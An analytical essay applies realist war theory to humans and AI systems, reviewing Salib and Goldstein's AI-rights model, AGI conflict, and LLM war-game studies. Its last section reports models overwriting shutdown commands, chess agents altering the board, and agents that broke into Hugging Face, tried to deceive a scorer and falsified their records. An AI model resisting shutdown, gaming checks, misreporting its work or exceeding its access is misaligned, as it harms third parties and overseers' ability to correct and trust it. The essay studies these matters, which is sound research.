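| **AIs ignore** | 3,000 for each | AIs 0, humans 5,000 |
| **AIs attack** | AIs 5,000, humans 0 | 1,000 for each |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, so both sides attack and each gets 1,000 instead of 3,000. Threatening to punish the AIs would not help because they already expect humans to destroy them.

Salib and Goldstein first consider giving AIs a right against deletion or forced changes to their goals, while still letting humans make them work. The AIs must get a payoff of more than 1,000 to prefer obeying to fighting, and humans must keep more than 3,000 to prefer this arrangement to leaving the AIs alone. A total of 5,000 can meet both conditions. But if a one-sided attack yields only 3,999, humans cannot give up 1,000 and still keep 3,000. The AIs would also doubt that the right would last, because humans would gain by taking it away.

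Salib and Goldstein prefer to give AIs the right to make contracts, own property and sue for damages. An AI might supply a cure for a disease in return for computing time, and both sides would be better off. A contract not to destroy each other would be useless, since a breach would leave nobody to enforce it. But a long series of small bargains could make peace worth more than conquest. AIs with property would also have something to lose, so the law could deter them with fines.

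Suppose, to use invented figures, that trade adds 2,500 to what each side gets from peace. Peace is now worth 5,500, more than the 5,000 from a one-sided attack. Attacking is still the best response to an attack, so the game has become a stag hunt. The only remaining reason to attack is fear that the other side will, and each side should keep the peace only if it thinks the chance of that is at most one third.

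Trade can only keep the peace if both sides gain enough from it. If trade is worth 2,500 to humans but only 1,000 to the AIs, the AIs still do better by attacking. Humans will foresee this and attack too, although they would have preferred peace. Later modelling of the game finds a similar pattern when humans and AIs already depend on each other economically. Moderate dependence does not prevent war, while deep dependence makes peace possible but not certain.

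Salib and Goldstein expect humans to have something to sell even if AIs become better at everything. Suppose that in an hour an AI can produce 100 units of research or 10 repairs, and a person can produce 1 unit of research or 5 repairs. Each repair the AI does means 10 fewer units of research, so it gains by paying people to do repairs. But an AI that wants the land and electricity people use could gain more by taking them. The argument works only if the AI gains more from trade than it could get by force, and the value of repairs alone does not guarantee that.

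Trade may also do little about a shift in power. In the earlier example with two pots, suppose trade adds 20 percent to the second pot and a war would wipe out this gain. The best possible peace for humans rises from 3.2 to 4.2, so a deal becomes possible. But if the AI can set the terms later, it will leave them only what they could get by fighting, so peace will be worth 2.2 to them with or without trade. Humans would need to keep some bargaining power, for example by doing work that the AI needs and cannot force them to do. Dependence on trade can even provoke a war, as when Japan attacked the United States in 1941 after losing its supply of American oil.

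### Could more capable agents avoid war?

The Center on Long-Term Risk, which researches the worst outcomes advanced AI could cause, has studied whether AGIs would fight one another. In *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, Clifton starts from Fearon's causes of war and points out that AGIs might have remedies that governments lack. They could let rivals check their strength and intentions by inspecting copies of them. Two AGIs could also build a new system whose goal was to carry out their treaty.

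Clifton doubts that this would be enough. An AGI that stopped to make itself easier to inspect might fall behind its rivals, and early systems might be able to start a destructive conflict before they learned to make themselves trustworthy. Some agents may also be too complex for anyone to check.

The ability to make firm commitments can cause a war. Suppose two AGIs are dividing a pot worth 1, and war is worth 0.4 to each. If both stay flexible, they split the pot evenly. If only one commits to fighting unless it gets 0.55, the other accepts 0.45. If both commit, their demands add up to 1.1, so they fight. Each expects to do better by committing if it thinks the other is less than 50% likely to commit. If both think so, both commit and they fight, even though neither wanted to.

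AGIs might also care about harming each other. Clifton suggests that training could produce spite if it rewards agents for outscoring their opponents. Suppose each AGI values an outcome at its own share minus half of its rival's, like the hostile Norland in the earlier table. If each is equally likely to win a war that destroys 20 percent of the pot, the range of shares that both prefer to fighting narrows from 0.4–0.6 to about 0.47–0.53.

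Clifton's remedies would work less well between AGIs and humans, because humans could inspect a copy of an AGI but the AGI could not inspect a copy of a government. The AGI would have to judge humans' promises as one state judges another's. Salib and Goldstein find the same problem with rights against shutdown.

### Two sides of similar strength

Even where the bargaining model applies, we cannot use it to predict which conflicts will end in war. Gartzke (1999), in *War Is in the Error Term*, argued that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and compared explaining a particular war to explaining why a coin landed heads. So Goldstein's causes may give us reason to expect a higher risk of war than usual, but not to conclude that a war would happen.

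The model is most useful when the two sides are of roughly similar strength. Goldstein sets aside AI systems far stronger than humans because they would lose almost nothing in a war. If an AI had a 99 percent chance of winning and the war would destroy only 1 percent of the stakes, it could expect to get about 98 percent of them by fighting. Both sides could still do better with a deal, but it would leave humans with at most about 2 percent. Salib and Goldstein also limit their argument to AIs of moderate power, and regard today's systems as too weak to compete with humans strategically.

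Both works treat humanity as one player and AI systems as another. Salib and Goldstein defend this for AIs by pointing out that millions of copies with the same goals might act as one. Humans are harder to treat this way. Salib and Goldstein observe that a company that shuts down an AI gets most of the benefit, while anyone the AI expects to side with it shares the risk of retaliation. A company could therefore provoke a war that people as a whole would rather avoid.

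AI systems may be divided too, and Goldstein suggests building them to different designs to make it harder for them to combine against humans. But divisions on both sides would also make peace harder to arrange. An AI that made a deal with one government would still have to worry about the others, and a government could not assume that a deal with one AI bound the rest.

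## How do language models behave in security-dilemma games and simulated crises?

Goldstein's war between humans and AI systems is hypothetical, but researchers can already put language models in the situations realists describe and record what they do. Most of these experiments ask a model to play a state. A few tests and one serious incident also show how models behave when no one has assigned them a role.

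### A security dilemma with four models

Chupilkin (2026), in *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, had copies of the same model play a game against each other. In each round, the players chose simultaneously whether to attack or do nothing. The game ended when anyone attacked or after ten rounds, a limit the players did not know about. He used GPT-5 and GPT-5 Mini from OpenAI, Sonnet from Anthropic and Gemini from Google.

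He then changed the basic game in one way at a time, by adding a third player, telling the players that the tenth round was the last, or letting them send each other messages. Each model played each version 20 times, for a total of 320 games. The table gives the percentage that ended in war. The rates for single models are calculated from the averages and changes he reports.

| Model | Basic game | Three players | Known last round | Messages |
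|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 95 | 100 | 100 | 90 |
| Gemini | 90 | 100 | 100 | 50 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 75 | 95 | 100 | 30 |
| Sonnet | 0 | 30 | 100 | 0 |
| All four | 65 | 81.3 | 100 | 42.5 |

The models wrote down their reasons before each choice. In the basic game, GPT-5 attacked, writing that "attacking guarantees I avoid the worst payoff". Sonnet wrote that it was holding back to find out whether the other side would cooperate, and later that getting the best outcome once was not worth ending a run of good ones. Chupilkin had not told the players whether several peaceful rounds were worth more than one, so the two models may simply have made different assumptions about this.

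When the last round was known in advance, Gemini reasoned by backward induction. In round ten, attacking is better whatever the other player does, because there are no later rounds to affect. Both players will therefore attack in round ten whatever happens in round nine, so attacking is better in round nine too. The same reasoning applies to every earlier round, and 60 of the 80 wars began in round one.

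Adding a third player made war more common partly because one more player could attack. If GPT-5 Mini attacks half the time, two copies will avoid war in a quarter of games and three copies in an eighth, even if no copy becomes more aggressive. Applied to all four models, this calculation predicts war in about 71 percent of three-player games. The actual rate was about ten points higher, mostly because Sonnet went from never fighting to fighting in 6 games out of 20. Chupilkin connects this result to Waltz's view that a world with two great powers is more stable. But Waltz's argument was about allies changing sides, and the game has no alliances.

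Allowing messages reduced war, but probably not by reassuring anyone. Players could read each other's messages only from the second round on, and nearly all the wars began in the first. First-round wars still fell from 51 to 33, so the prospect of talking, or the mention of it in the instructions, seems to have been enough to reduce them. Messages may have helped to keep the peace later. In one game, GPT-5 proposed that any player who wanted to attack should announce it a round ahead, so that nobody would have to fear a surprise.

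### Greed or fear?

Chupilkin told the players that the best outcome was to attack while the other did nothing. Peace came second, war with both attacking third, and doing nothing while the other attacked last. Norland had the same preferences when it wanted to dominate Merrow, and they produce a prisoner's dilemma. The instructions made every player a greedy state, so the war rates cannot show whether security-seekers would fight from fear alone.

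The models' stated reasons do not settle the matter either. In a three-player game, GPT-5 gave both motives, writing that attacking would bring its best outcome if the others held back and avoid its worst if they did not. When Chupilkin sorted the reasons by type, 28 percent of those in the basic game were about precaution and 51 percent about keeping cooperation going. But a ten-round peace produces 20 written reasons and a first-round war only two, so these figures mostly describe the peaceful games.

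Swapping the top two outcomes would turn the game into a stag hunt. Knowing which round was last would then give nobody a reason to start a war, because doing nothing would still be the best reply to a peaceful opponent. If the models kept fighting after the swap, fear would be a plausible explanation, and so would a habit of repeating the prisoner's dilemma argument, which they must have read many times.

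### Simulated nuclear crises

Kenneth Payne of King's College London used a much richer setting in *AI Arms and Influence*. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two invented nuclear powers that resembled the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. State Alpha had 1,944 nuclear warheads, while State Beta had 347 but a much larger army. Each turn, both leaders announced an intention and chose an action, which did not have to match it. They had 30 options, from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally the simulation replaced a nuclear-level choice with a more extreme one to represent an accident, and only the affected side knew it was an accident.

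Each pair of models met six times and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games. Payne wrote seven scenarios. Three had no deadline. In one of these, allies were watching a territorial dispute as a test of resolve. The other four had a deadline. In one of these, the two sides competed for mineral rights that would go to whoever held more territory on turn 15.

At least one side used nuclear weapons in 95 percent of the games, usually without reaching all-out war. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when losing. The models otherwise differed a good deal. In the dispute that the allies were watching, the game between Claude and Gemini escalated to threats against major cities and ended after 16 turns. When GPT-5.2 played itself in the same scenario, neither side went beyond hinting at nuclear weapons in 40 turns. Payne concludes that the character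 of the player mattered more than the structure of the situation. He presents this as a challenge to Waltz and Mearsheimer, who expect states in similar positions to behave alike.

He adds that GPT-5.2 lost every game against the other models when there was no deadline, although it had 57 percent of the nuclear power. But in the display of forces he reprints, the state with 57 percent of the nuclear power has only 39 percent of the conventional power, so it is hard to say which state was stronger.

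The scoring also limits what the results can show. Each turn, the side that chose the more aggressive action gained territory from the other. A state that only wanted to keep its territory could not do so by holding back, and it could not build fortresses. GPT-5.2's restraint was therefore bound to fail against an opponent that kept escalating. These defeats follow largely from the rules, although Payne says they confirm Mearsheimer's prediction that others will exploit a restrained state.

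GPT-5.2 behaved very differently in games with a deadline. It won six of its eight, and twice simulated accidents escalated its choices to all-out nuclear war. But the deadline scenarios also raised the stakes. In one, Payne told the leaders that whoever struck first would probably survive. In another, he told them that all options had to be considered when the alternative was national annihilation. He accepts that he cannot fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the rest of the scenario.

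### Do the two studies conflict?

The two studies conflict less than Payne's conclusion suggests. Chupilkin varied the situation each model faced and found that this pushed nearly every model in the same direction, while Payne compared models in the same situation and found that they behaved differently. Chupilkin's table contains both results. In the basic game, the war rate ranged from 0 to 95 percent depending on the model, a wider gap than any of his changes to the situation produced on average. Once the players knew which round was last, the differences between models disappeared.

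Waltz could accept these results, because he never tried to explain individual governments' choices and relied on competition to punish bad ones. Neither experiment includes that kind of competition, because a model that loses a game starts the next one unchanged. The results count more heavily against the version of realism that treats states as billiard balls, whose internal differences don't matter. An observer who knew only the players' positions in the basic game would have predicted the same behavior from Sonnet and GPT-5, and would have been badly wrong about one of them.

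The studies disagree about which models are peaceful. Anthropic's model never started a war in Chupilkin's basic game, while Payne calls Claude "a calculating hawk". OpenAI's GPT-5 was the most warlike of Chupilkin's four models, while GPT-5.2 was the most restrained of Payne's three until it faced a deadline. Different model versions may explain some of this, since Payne tested a later OpenAI model and Chupilkin does not specify which Sonnet he used. Models may also have no fixed character across games. If so, "who is playing" explains less than Payne thinks, because a model's character would depend partly on how the researcher describes the situation.

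### Other simulated crises

Drinkall (2025) also found large differences between models in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, which ran 90 simulated conflicts with GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1. All three models attacked civilian targets in some simulations, but Llama chose about 3.5 such strikes per simulation and Gemini 0.9. The models also accepted more harm to civilians in later turns than in earlier ones. Rivera and colleagues (2024), as summarised in *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), put models in charge of eight states. Arms races began even from neutral starting conditions, and all five models escalated in some form.

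*LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) gives a milder picture. The study gave six models the briefings and lists of options from four crisis exercises that students at American universities had played in groups. The models chose the same action as the students 25 to 54 percent of the time in the first round and 16 to 33 percent in the second. Every model chose more severe actions in the second round than in the first, but the models mostly explained their choices in terms of stability, economic interest and cooperation, and rarely in terms of weakening a rival.

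That finding is weak evidence against realism. Each model made the decisions for all the countries in an exercise, so it never faced an opponent whose intentions it did not know. The most common category of explanation, strategic stability, also included deterrence and the balance of power, so some realist reasoning probably fell under it.

### What can role-play show?

How a researcher describes a scene can change what a model does in it. In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) had models control agents on a grid. The agents used energy every step and died when it ran out, but the researchers never told them to survive. In one test, two starving agents stood side by side with no food in reach. GPT-4o killed the other agent for its energy in 83.3 percent of trials, but in only 16.7 percent when the prompt called the situation a game. Gemini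 2.5 Pro attacked half the time under either description, and the Claude models never did. The GPT-4o percentages look like five trials in six and one in six, which is too few trials for the exact figures to mean much.

The researchers also ordered agents to fetch treasure through a poison zone that could kill them. GPT-4o obeyed in a third of trials, although it always obeyed when the path was safe. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro went in every time. If these models have a survival instinct, they don't all share it, and some of the most capable acted against it to complete a task.

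Payne gave each model a leader's personality to play as well as a state. He described State Beta's leader as unpredictable and "intuitive with bravado", and Gemini later used the same phrase to explain its own conduct. Payne says each model kept its style whichever leader it played. This is good evidence that the personalities don't explain everything, but they may still have encouraged Gemini's wilder moves.

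These games are also weak evidence about states because the models have learned from a great deal of writing about strategy, probably including Waltz, Jervis and their critics. When Gemini reasons backward from round ten, it shows that it can apply the theory, not that a government would. Chupilkin offers the games only as an inexpensive way to explore how a mechanism works and to generate hypotheses. They suit that purpose because a researcher can rerun a simulated crisis without the deadline, which is impossible with a real crisis such as July 1914.

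A model that fights for State Beta's survival in a role-play has not shown that it cares about its own survival. Role-play reveals more about how a model might act or advise if given a similar role, which matters because armed forces are already trying out language models as planning aids. GPT-5.2's games also show that restraint in one setting does not guarantee restraint in another.

### Different goals in the same position

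Mearsheimer and Omohundro both play down the role of final goals. A direct test of their view would keep the players' positions fixed and change only their goals, but nobody appears to have run one with language models playing states. Chupilkin kept the goals fixed and changed the position, while Payne's scenarios often changed both.

The closest experiment involved an auction. According to the survey *AI Agent Behavioral Science* (2025), language-model agents with different objectives came to specialise in different niches, and did so more strongly when they had more resources. Their goals therefore affected their behaviour. But auction rules protect bidders, and agents that buy different things may still all want money.

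Payne's games may contain an accidental version of the test. He suggests that training taught GPT-5.2 to value avoiding escalation for its own sake, while Claude played to win. If that is right, two models in similar positions had different final goals and behaved very differently. But he inferred these goals from what the models wrote and did in the same games, so the games are not independent evidence that the goals caused the behaviour.

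A better test could start from the stag hunt version of Chupilkin's game and give each state money to spend on arms or on its own projects. One state would want to spread its religion, another to get rich and a third to protect its forests. If all three bought similar amounts of arms, that would support the claim that final goals matter little.

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) gives a reason to expect mixed results. Tarsney finds some truth in the idea that power is useful for many goals, but argues that we cannot always tell which of two options gives an agent more power without knowing what it wants. A trading state might gain more power from a port, and a missionary state from a radio station. He thinks the prediction that agents will seek power works better for those with a good chance of absolute or nearly absolute power. The test should therefore include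 a state strong enough to dominate the others as well as evenly matched states.

### What models do to finish a task

Outside such games, models have sometimes resisted shutdown or broken rules to complete a task. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) describes two examples, though it mainly warns researchers against reading human motives into AI systems, as some once did with apes that learned signs. In one experiment, agents playing chess against a very strong program occasionally altered the board in their own favour, especially when told they could not win by normal play. In another, models received an instruction to shut down partway through a set of maths problems, and some overwrote the shutdown command despite explicit instructions not to.

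The second result resembles Omohundro's chess robot, which has a reason to resist being unplugged, but it can be explained without assuming that the models wish to survive. They had one instruction to finish the problems and another to stop, and their training may have rewarded finishing more than stopping.

The Hugging Face break-in of July 2026 is a much larger example of agents seeking access to complete a task. Two researchers from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI and described the break-in in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). A mistake in the cybersecurity test the agents were taking gave many of them impossible tasks. About 1,200 agents found a way to communicate, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them, and about 700 joined the attack.

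METR concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test was scored, rather than to steal the answers. They had already found a way to produce the answers, but they believed the scorer would also read the record of their work and disqualify any agent that had cheated, so they looked for ways to deceive the scorer. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never put that check in place. Some agents also worked on falsifying their own records, and about 7 percent of the records METR examined contained small falsified parts.

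These conclusions are provisional. The researchers had more than a thousand very long records to read, so they delegated much of the work to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. A small part of the agents' activity was missing from the data, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published report.

The incident is a better fit for the argument that power is useful than for the argument that states seek it because others threaten them. The agents sought access because it might help them pass a test, and no rival was trying to destroy them. Their activity wound down after many of their runs ended. This supports Thorstad's second claim, that agents will pursue useful means, more than his third, that they will pursue them to the point of catastrophe. It is still worrying that the agents attacked another company for something as minor as a test score, and METR found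 that they recognised the attack was outside their task.

The agents also dealt with one another quite differently from Mearsheimer's great powers. They divided up the work, developed rules for telling each other to wait or stop, and in some cases risked failing their own tasks to get information for the group. But they had little reason to compete, because one agent's success took nothing from another. Their cooperation is therefore weak evidence of how agents would behave if only one could have what they all wanted.
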